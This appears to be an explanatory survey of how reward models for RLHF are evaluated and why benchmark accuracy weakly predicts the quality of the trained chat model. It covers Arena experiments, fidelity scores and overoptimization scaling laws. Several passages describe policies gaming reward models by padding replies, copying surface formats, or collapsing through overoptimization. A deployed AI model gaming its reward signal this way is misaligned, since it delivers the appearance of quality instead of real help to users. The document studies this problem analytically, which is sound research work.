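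Even a reward with no information can appear to help. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained language models with random rewards, eight times from each starting checkpoint. Accuracy rose in six runs and fell in two from one checkpoint, and fell in all eight from another. Correct rewards did about 90 points better than random ones from both checkpoints, so the two were easy to tell apart, but two good reward models will rarely differ by that much. A few runs with random rewards are therefore a useful check on whether the pipeline produces gains even when the reward is uninformative.

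The reward model has a random seed too. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size, using five seeds for pretraining and five for fine-tuning. Their accuracies were almost the same. The largest models averaged 69.2% on conversations with an assistant, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet on both tasks they checked, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best.

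A claim about a method of making reward models, such as using a new set of preference data, needs more training runs than a claim about one finished reward model. A team would have to train several reward models with each method and several policies with each reward model. Comparing two methods, with three reward models per method and three policies per reward model, would take 18 policy runs.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

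The best-known controlled comparison is the training experiment behind Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the reward model benchmark that Frick and colleagues released in 2024. They chose nine popular general-purpose reward models that had done well on RewardBench, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. They then used each one to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The training used 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and the rest from two tests of knowledge and mathematics. For each prompt, the starting model wrote 16 replies, with varying amounts of randomness to make them more diverse. All nine reward models then scored the same 128,000 replies.

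Each training pair combined a reward model's top-scoring reply to a prompt with a rejected reply from a lower rank. That rank was drawn at random for each prompt and was the same for all nine reward models. If the ninth rank was drawn, the rejected reply for each reward model was the one it had ranked ninth. Without this rule, one reward model's pairs might by chance have had a clearer contrast than another's.

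DPO then trained one policy on each set of 8,000 pairs, with the same settings each time. The pairs depended only on the order of the scores, so differences in scale had no effect. This made identical settings fairer than they would have been with PPO, but it also meant the experiment could not test whether the size of a reward model's score differences helps or hurts training.

Frick and colleagues put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three unmodified Llama models. The site collected 12,190 blind votes, or about 2,030 per model, with these results:

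| Reward model used in training | Arena Score | 95% interval | Score adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 1228 | 1218–1238 | 1229 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 1203 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 1201 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 1185 |
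| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting policy) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | 1177 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 1170 |
| None (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | 1152 | 1143–1162 | 1152 |

The trained policies scored between 1172 and 1216 on Arena's scale, where a model that leads another by d points wins 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes that pick a winner. The 44-point gap between the best and worst policies corresponds to 56% of those votes. The choice of reward model therefore mattered, but a visitor who compared these two policies on one prompt could hardly have told which was better overall.

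The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, gained 38 points over the starting policy. This closed about three quarters of the gap to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. After the adjustment for length and formatting, it closed about three fifths of the gap, so part of the gain probably came from style. The adjustment did not change the order of the top five reward models.

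Four of the nine policies scored two to six points below the starting policy. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the difference between two scores has a margin of about 14, and these drops are too small to show that the reward models made the policy worse. Still, none of the four produced a gain close to Athene's. ArmoRM's lead of 11 points over the starting policy is also within the margin, so it is uncertain too. The four highest-scoring reward models clearly improved the policy.

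A larger reward model did not always produce a better policy. InternLM2-7B-Reward finished 31 points ahead of the 20-billion-parameter model in the same family, and the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, came last.

The experiment also needed fewer votes than separate head-to-head contests would have. Voters compared each pair of models about 190 times, which leaves a margin of error of about seven percentage points on each pair's win rate. That margin is too wide to distinguish even the best policy's 56% win rate against the worst from an even split. The Bradley–Terry formula narrows the margins by using every model's results against all the others.

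LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the work, states that the final scores "depend solely on the reward model used". The paper makes that claim only about differences that are not noise. The intervals in the table cover noise in the votes but not variation between training runs, because each reward model trained only one policy.

If retraining with a new seed changed a policy's score with a standard deviation of five points, the margin of error for the difference between two reward models would grow from about 14 points to 20. The top four would still lead the bottom four by at least 24 points, but the order within each group would mean very little.

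Frick and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only nine reward models, with one starting policy and one algorithm. They note that PPO may be more prone to overoptimization than DPO, or may need different qualities in a reward model. They therefore present the scores as results for this base model and this kind of training, not as a general ranking.

### EnGRICH: the same controls with online training

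*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller comparison in which the policy kept generating new replies during training. It compares four generative reward models, which write a critique of two replies and then choose the better one. All four started from Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google. Outcome-GRPO learned only from whether its choice was correct. RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF were also rewarded for critiques that resembled human ones. EnGRICH, the paper's new method, used another model during training to list the points a good critique should cover and check each critique against the list.

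Each reward model trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small chat model from Alibaba. The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each reply's score with the scores of other replies to the same prompt instead of estimating an expected score. Every run lasted 100 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight replies per prompt. The prompts, settings and limit on reply length were the same for all four runs.

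These reward models choose between replies and don't give scores, so Li and colleagues held a tournament for each prompt. A reply dropped out after two losses, and its final rank became its reward:

reward = 1 − (rank − 1) / 7

The best of the eight replies received 1, the second best about 0.86, and the worst 0. All four reward models therefore produced rewards on the same scale, which removes the main objection to using identical settings. A tournament of eight takes 14 or 15 comparisons, so 6,400 prompts require at least 89,600 critiques for each policy.

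The evaluators were independent of the reward models. In IFEval, a program checks whether a reply follows precise instructions. The other tests were length-corrected AlpacaEval and the creative writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, where GPT-5.5 was the judge.

| Test (scores in %) | Starting policy | Trained with Outcome-GRPO | Trained with RC-GRPO | Trained with RM-NLHF | Trained with EnGRICH |
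|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 84.84 | 83.73 | 83.55 | 84.10 | 87.06 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 39.63 | 40.54 | 40.21 | 40.43 | 42.80 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 15.24 | 19.19 | 18.87 | 19.74 | 21.43 |

EnGRICH's policy came first on all three tests. The other three policies beat the starting policy on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use an LLM judge, but scored slightly below it on IFEval. A team that had run only the first two tests would have missed this possible decline.

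The differences are small, however. On IFEval's 541 prompts, the EnGRICH policy passed 12 more than the starting policy, and the other policies passed four to seven fewer. If the EnGRICH policy and the starting policy had different results on 38 or more prompts, a net gain of 12 would be within the 95% margin of error. On the tests with an LLM judge, EnGRICH led the next-best reward model by 2.3 and 1.7 percentage points, far less than the roughly ten points that Anand found a single judge could reliably detect on similar benchmarks.

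All three first places came from tests of the same trained policy, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence. One lucky training run could have raised all of the policy's scores, and Li and colleagues report no repeated policy runs. Three runs for each reward model, or 12 in total, would give a first idea of how much luck affected the scores.

The comparison is also better evidence about these four reward models than about the methods used to train them. RC-GRPO needs human critiques, so it used only 12,000 pairs of replies for training, while Outcome-GRPO, RM-NLHF and EnGRICH used about 60,000. Its lower scores may be due to the smaller dataset as much as to the method.

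## Do reward models with higher test scores train better chat models?

Training a chat model with every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench. This works only if more accurate reward models usually train better chat models. In most experiments so far the link is weak, and in a few, more accurate reward models trained worse chat models.

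### Four reward models, almost the same chat model

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried two common ways of improving a reward model, using more varied training data and making the model larger. They trained four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, they trained one on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons made with AI ratings, and the other on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five more datasets. They then used each reward model to train a separate copy of Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model, with PPO, always on UltraFeedback's prompts.

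The overall average in the table covers 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. One of these tests, GSM, consists of grade-school math problems.

| Reward model | RewardBench (%) | GSM after PPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO (%) | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 46.0 | – | 56.8 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
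| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

All four reward models improved the policy by about five or six points. But the one with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest of the four policies, and the one with the lowest score trained the second best. The policies' average scores differ by only 1.2 points. If repeated training runs varied with a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two policies would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so a second set of runs could easily change the order. A lead of almost 19 points on RewardBench brought no visible benefit in this experiment, but that doesn't show that a high score does harm.

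The differences on GSM are larger, and Ivison and colleagues attribute most of the best policy's lead to them. Every GSM score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests the test had 200 questions. The seven-point gap between the best and worst policies would then be 14 questions. If only one of those two policies was right on more than about 50 questions, a net lead of 14 would be within the 95% margin of error.

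Repeating the experiment with Llama 3 8B as the starting model slightly strengthens the evidence for an effect on reasoning. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter reward model with the 70-billion-parameter one raised the reasoning score from 57.0 to 60.8 and the overall average from 64.9 to 65.8. Keeping the larger reward model but switching to a prompt set with more mathematics and code had a much larger effect on the average, lowering it to 58.9.

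Before PPO, the larger reward model performed much better than the smaller one, which was trained on the same data. Using the larger model to pick the best of 16 replies from the starting policy raised the average on a set of long-answer tests by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. After PPO, the policy trained with the larger reward model scored 0.6 points higher in the overall average than the one trained with the smaller.

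### Ninety pairs with a known ground truth

Ivison and colleagues could judge their policies only by benchmarks, which may miss what the policies learned from a reward model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built a synthetic experiment in which the true quality of every reply is known. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each one. They then treated each reward model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs.

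For each pair, accuracy was the copy's rate of agreement with the ground truth on RewardBench's replies. The result of training was the share of the possible gain that the copy's policy achieved:

share of gain = (score with the copy − starting score) / (score with the ground truth − starting score)

All the scores in this formula come from the ground-truth reward model. If training with the ground truth raises a policy's score from 1.0 to 3.0, and training with the copy raises it only to 2.2, training with the copy produces 60% of the possible gain.

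The rank correlation between accuracy and this share, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems too harsh for these numbers, but they are right that reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. In PPO, the most accurate copy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, about what it would get by ranking second every time. Picking one of the nine copies at random would give an average of 0.31.

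A reward model's accuracy on one kind of prompt also poorly predicted its policy's results on that kind. After PPO, results on chat prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on safety pairs but only 0.35 with accuracy on ordinary chat pairs. For mathematics, the correlation between accuracy and results was just 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO. A reward model that improves on mathematics pairs therefore may not train a policy that is better at mathematics.

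A reward model's test accuracy best predicted the chat model's performance after PPO when the test compared excellent replies with average ones, but comparing average replies with poor ones worked better for best-of-N sampling. A likely reason is that PPO changes the policy more, so more of the replies the reward model scores are good.

The link between a reward model's accuracy and the chat model's performance may well be weaker outside this experiment. Randomly reversed labels produce fairly random errors, while real reward models make systematic errors that a policy can learn to exploit, such as overrating long replies. The 90 pairs also come from only ten reward models, all built on the same base model, and PPO ran without a KL penalty.

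### A reward model that is too accurate?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that language models performed best when trained with moderately accurate reward models, and worse with the most accurate ones.

The policies were three versions of T5, an older language model from Google, with about 60, 220 and 770 million parameters. They wrote long answers to ambiguous factual questions, using passages supplied with each question. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. To get reward models of different quality, the team saved them at different points in training. Their accuracy ranged from 49 to 69% for relevance, 64 to 77% for factuality and 44 to 70% for completeness. After training a policy with PPO on each reward model, the team used another reward model for the same task to grade the policy's answers.

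The best policies came from reward models in the middle of these ranges, on all three tasks and at all three sizes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models lead the policy to overfit. The reward models that worked best otherwise had little in common. Compared with those of the most accurate models, their scores were higher and more varied for relevance, higher and less varied for factuality, and lower and more varied for completeness.

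The grading is a serious weakness. The models that graded the policies had accuracies of 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, almost the same as those of the best reward models they were meant to check, so a policy that got a higher grade may not have written better answers.

The result could also arise by chance. Chen and colleagues tested policies at regular intervals and looked for the best ones. If a team compared 20 reward models and accuracy made no difference, the most accurate one would fail to produce the best policy 95% of the time, and the best policy would usually come from a reward model of middling accuracy. To show that high accuracy does harm, the team would need repeated runs in which the most accurate reward models reliably produced worse policies.

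Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset, one family of small policies and one reward model design. Their experiment is a reason to doubt that the most accurate reward model is always best, but it is weak evidence that developers should aim for moderate accuracy.

### Larger reward models and longer replies

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that better reward models train better chat models in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report from the chip company Nvidia on training reasoning models. They trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same preference data. RewardBench scores rose steadily with size, from 92.0% to 95.2%. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same recipe.

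The 72-billion-parameter reward model produced the best chat model on Arena-Hard after a correction for style. That chat model also scored about three points higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, than the one trained with the smallest reward model. On coding tests, the choice of reward model changed the results by less than one point.

The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer replies. Its Arena-Hard score was much lower with the style correction than without it, so a team that looked only at the uncorrected score would have overrated the smallest reward model. Reply length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model.

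But the recipe, which had no KL penalty, suited the large reward model better. Wang and colleagues found that training with the smallest reward model tended to collapse without safeguards. In a separate test with that reward model, they started with a small KL penalty, then changed how they averaged the training loss over long and short replies, and finally limited the effect of extreme scores. The last two changes extended stable training from 350 steps to 950 and raised the style-corrected Arena-Hard score from 43.1 to 45.8. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, a different policy did about equally well with and without the safeguards. Some of the large reward model's advantage may therefore have come from needing less careful tuning, which is useful in practice, rather than from teaching better judgment.

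In their experience, reward models with low RewardBench scores usually trained poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not always train the best policy. They suspect that gains above about 90% matter little and that a reward model's vulnerability to tricks such as padding matters more.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, looked for a better measure of generative reward models, whose written explanations can be checked along with their verdicts. They began with two whose accuracies were almost identical:

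| Test | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B (%) | Accuracy of RRM-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| PPE human preferences | 65.2 | 65.1 |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were then each used as the reward model to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on a mix of chat, science, coding and instruction-following tests. The policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed because of overoptimization, which the reward models' accuracy scores had not predicted.

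Lai and colleagues found a difference in the explanations. Suppose someone says that they froze during a presentation. One reply offers sympathy and a short bulleted list of advice, while the other lectures them about the amygdala. A reward model should prefer the first reply because it is kind. If the model prefers it because of the bulleted list, an accuracy test still counts the choice as correct, but a chat model trained with that reward model may learn to write bulleted lists to people in distress.

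To detect such cases, Lai and colleagues gave each test pair a reference explanation of why one reply is better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote these explanations. For HelpSteer3 it combined comments from human reviewers, and for the other two tests it worked backwards from the known answer. Gemini then checked whether each reward model's explanation identified the same decisive reasons. The resulting fidelity score counts a verdict only if both the choice and the reasons are right:

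fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons)

On HelpSteer3, the accuracies of Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B differed by less than one percentage point, but 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 59.0% of RRM-32B's. Qwen3-14B's fidelity score was therefore 44.5%, and RRM-32B's was 30.6%.

Lai and colleagues then compared the scores of several reward models with the average results of the policies trained with them. The fidelity score correlated with those results at 0.92 to 0.96, and plain accuracy at only 0.22 to 0.38. The published figures are consistent with a set of just seven reward models: RRM-32B, two ordinary Qwen3 models, and four that Lai and colleagues trained themselves.

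With seven reward models, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.9. One collapsed policy can also have a large effect. Leaving out RRM-32B and recalculating from the published scores gives a less dramatic contrast:

| Correlation with average policy results | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all seven reward models | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
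| Fidelity, all seven | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better than accuracy on every test, but accuracy no longer looks useless. Most of the headline difference between them comes from one reward model whose problem didn't show up in its accuracy score. That miss matters because developers would want to avoid a collapse, but one example can't show how often fidelity would predict others.

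Four of the seven reward models also came from an experiment designed to change fidelity. At each of two sizes, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Lai and colleagues trained one reward model to choose the right reply and another to choose it for the right reasons. Training for correct verdicts alone raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7 to 89.2%, but its policy's average result fell from 58.1 to 57.6. Training for sound reasons as well gave almost the same accuracy, 89.8%, and a policy average of 59.7. At 14 billion parameters, the policy averages were 59.4 for correct verdicts alone and 61.7 for sound reasons too. These pairs are more persuasive than the correlations because the reward models in each pair were trained differently mainly in whether their reasons counted. However, Lai and colleagues report only one result per policy, and the gains are about two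 points.

The advantage did not extend to MultiChallenge, where the policy trained with the ordinary Qwen3-14B scored highest, at 58.6%. The policy trained with the larger reward model taught to judge for sound reasons scored 55.7%. Across the six policies with published scores, MultiChallenge performance had a correlation of only about 0.27 with the reward models' fidelity on HelpSteer3. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence about performance in long conversations.

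The score also relies heavily on Gemini, which wrote the reference explanations and checked the answers. Human reviewers mostly agreed with its checks, but they reviewed only 53 verdicts. A reward model could also give a good reason that the reference explanation doesn't mention. Ordinary reward models don't give any reasons that could be checked.

No other group appears to have tested the fidelity score against training results. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), released the same month, proposes a similar measure called rationale consistency, which compares a reward model's reasoning with people's reasoning. Adding this measure to a reward model's training improved the creative writing of the resulting chat model by 7% on Arena-Hard. This supports the idea that a reward model's reasons matter, but it doesn't test the fidelity score.

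### Reasoning judges that trained worse writers

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that reward models that reason before choosing trained worse policies in most of their comparisons than those that give only a verdict, though we might expect the opposite if sound reasons matter. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories, some by giving only a verdict and others by reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on pairs of Reddit stories and their votes, served as the ground truth. They then used the smaller judges to train policies to write stories, using DPO on newly generated replies.

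The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judge trained the policy with the higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. In five of the eight, the lead was larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

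The choice of stopping point could reverse a result. With a trained reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating peaked at 803, higher than it ever got with an untrained and far less accurate version of the same judge. By the final step, however, it had fallen to 501, while the policy trained with the untrained judge was at 542.

Raychev and colleagues are cautious about what caused these differences. The reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning and the verdict-only judges by imitation, so the two groups differed in more than reasoning. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct verdicts without checking the reasons, the same approach that increased unsound reasons in Lai and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the judges may have learned reasoning that worked on human stories but not on the policy's stories, but did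 not test this.

The ground-truth ratings may also have been biased toward the verdict-only side, because they came from a verdict-only judge in the same model family. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only side's story in 42, close to an even split. A high rating also did not guarantee good writing. At the highest-rated point of one verdict-only run, 94% of the policy's stories had the same opening line.

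### A threshold, or the wrong measure?

Higher accuracy often fails to produce a better policy, and there are two possible explanations. Improving a reward model past some threshold may hardly matter, or it may still matter but accuracy doesn't measure the qualities that help train a better policy.

The idea of a threshold fits Ivison and colleagues' finding that all four reward models produced similar gains, and Wang and colleagues' observation that low-scoring reward models usually train poor policies. But the threshold would have to differ widely between experiments. A RewardBench score of 61% was enough in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, while the weakest reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* scored 92% and still trained a noticeably worse policy than the strongest.

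A threshold also can't explain why equally accurate reward models train very different policies. If every reward model above the threshold were good enough, RRM-32B should have trained about as good a policy as Qwen3-14B did. There also shouldn't have been a gap of 44 Arena points between the policies in Frick and colleagues' experiment, because all nine reward models had already done well on RewardBench.

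Some of the weak correlations have a simpler statistical cause. If every reward model in a comparison has an accuracy between 73 and 76%, accuracy can predict little about the chat models they train, just as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players. Wen and colleagues deliberately created a wider range of reward model quality and found a clearer link between accuracy and chat model performance.

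But a narrow range of scores can't be the whole explanation either. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) chose 13 reward models with widely varying scores on RewardBench 2. They trained four small policies with each reward model, three times per policy, for 156 runs. A separate reward model served as the ground truth. Even with this range and repeated runs, the rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4, and for some policies it was negative.

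Shang and colleagues also tried a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model still scores the rejected replies below what the policy's replies usually get, since training is then unlikely to make those replies more common. This version usually predicted the results better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. Changing the test material may also help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

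Accuracy seems most useful for comparing reward models that are otherwise alike. Wen and colleagues' ten reward models differed only in the noise in their labels, and Wang and colleagues' four differed mainly in size. In both cases, more accurate reward models tended to train better policies. The link was much weaker among reward models that came from different developers or were trained in different ways, probably because they also made different kinds of mistakes.

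On balance, the evidence suggests that accuracy is an incomplete measure. A very low score is a good reason to reject a reward model. But when two reward models from different developers both score well, a lead of two or three points is little help in choosing between them.

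## Why can an accurate reward model train a worse chat model?

An accuracy test uses a fixed set of replies, but the policy's replies change during training. An accurate reward model can still train a poor policy if the policy's replies stop resembling the test replies, if long training leads the policy to produce replies that the reward model overrates, or if the reward model's scores are too similar for the policy to learn much from them.

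### The policy stops writing the kind of replies in the test

Suppose labelers compared replies of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one because it contained more information. A reward model that scored only length might rank 75% of these pairs correctly. A policy trained with it then learns to write 600-word replies, and at that length people may prefer the shorter of two replies. If they do, the reward model ranks most pairs of the policy's replies wrongly, even though its test accuracy is still 75%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) attributes such shortcuts to inconsistent labels and to the tendency of neural networks to learn easy features such as length and phrasing.

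*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows how much a reward model's accuracy can depend on where the test replies come from. It compares a reward model trained only on replies from a public dataset with one trained only on replies written by the starting policy. The first ranked 76.2% of pairs correctly on the dataset's replies, compared with 63.0% for the second. The second was more accurate on the policy's replies, at 66.0% compared with 58.7%.

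Testing on the starting policy's replies helps only at the beginning of training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that collecting more comparisons of those replies does not solve the problem. Ordinary reward model training looks for the parameters θ₀ that give the lowest average loss on the starting policy's replies. Later in training, the policy needs a reward model with parameters θ*, which give the lowest loss on its current replies. By definition,

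loss of θ₀ on current replies ≥ loss of θ* on current replies

The two sides are usually equal only at the first step. A million more comparisons of the starting policy's replies would only bring the reward model closer to θ₀, the parameters that best fit people's preferences among those replies. The argument realistically assumes that no parameter setting reproduces people's preferences exactly. If one did, it would fit replies from early and late in training equally well.

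Collecting new comparisons during training would help, but it is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead give each old comparison a new weight:

weight = π_now(chosen) · π_now(rejected) / (π_start(chosen) · π_start(rejected))

If the policy has become 20 times as likely to write the chosen reply and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts ten times as much as before. The retrained reward model therefore fits the kind of replies the policy now writes. Retraining after every policy update would take too much computation, so the method retrains the reward model only occasionally. On a summarization task and a chatbot task, the method produced better policies than standard PPO and DPO.

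*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapted a reward model to the policy's current replies during PPO, and the policy improved faster. These results suggest that the shift in replies was holding back ordinary training. But reweighting can do little for replies that rarely appear in the old comparisons, such as 600-word answers in a dataset of short ones.

### Quality rises, then falls

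Measuring true quality throughout training would require an enormous number of human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the reply it scored higher as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then used each proxy to improve a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and used the gold model's scores as the measure of the policy's true quality.

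They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

With N at 16, d is about 1.4, and with N at 1,000 it is about 2.4. The gain in gold score, R, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-N sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

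Here α and β are fitted to each proxy's results, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α controls how quickly quality rises at first, and β controls how much the proxy's errors lower it later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

The best-of-N curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is zero. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the highest score rather than the distance at which it occurs.) The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

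The position of the peak matters when comparing reward models. Suppose reward model A has α = 1.2 and β = 0.4, and reward model B has α = 0.9 and β = 0.2. The formula gives these gains in true quality:

| Replies to choose from (N) | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Reward model B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Even without measurement error, a team that stops at 16 replies will prefer A, while one that continues to 64 will prefer B.

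The curves cross here because A helps more at first but also has the larger β. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, α was about the same for proxies of every size, and β fell as the proxies grew. The fitted curves are therefore higher for larger proxies at every distance beyond d = 1, and the gap widens with further training. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs were equally robust to training, whatever their size and amount of data. A reversal seems more likely between reward models that make different kinds of errors, such as the reasoning and verdict-only judges that Raychev and colleagues compared.

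### Why the gains turn into losses

One of Gao and colleagues' examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten replies to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 replies, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 replies, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. The curves show averages over many prompts, so single prompts can behave differently. The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people.

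Some disappointment is inevitable whenever a score contains noise, because picking the highest score also picks lucky errors. If true quality and the noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, then on average

gain in true quality = gain in score × V_true / (V_true + V_noise)

where V_true and V_noise are the variances of quality and noise. If the noise has a third of the variance of true quality, a gain of 2.0 in the score brings a true gain of 1.5. But noise of this kind only slows the improvement and never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data, which is the same shift that Ackermann and colleagues study.

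Training a new reward model on fresh comparisons should therefore postpone the decline. If a team splits the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

In their experiments, a KL penalty did not raise true quality at any given distance from the initial model. Its effect was much like stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, comparing two reward models under a strong penalty amounts to comparing them early in training.

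The proxies and the gold model were also built on the same GPT-3 family, so they may share errors that people would notice. The experiment can't detect the harm from training a policy toward those errors.

### Newer models show the same pattern

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-N experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and picked the best of up to 8,192 replies. The highest true quality reached with a proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 would add less than a tenth of the quality gained between 600 and 300,000.

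Their theory explains why a short training run may not reveal the value of more data. In a simplified model where quality follows a bell curve, the gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. Suppose the logarithm is 8 for one reward model and 11 for another that learned from more data. With K at 3, both have the same ceiling, about 2.4σ. With K at 20, the ceilings are 4.0σ and 4.7σ. A team that kept its policies close to the starting point might conclude that the extra data had been worthless.

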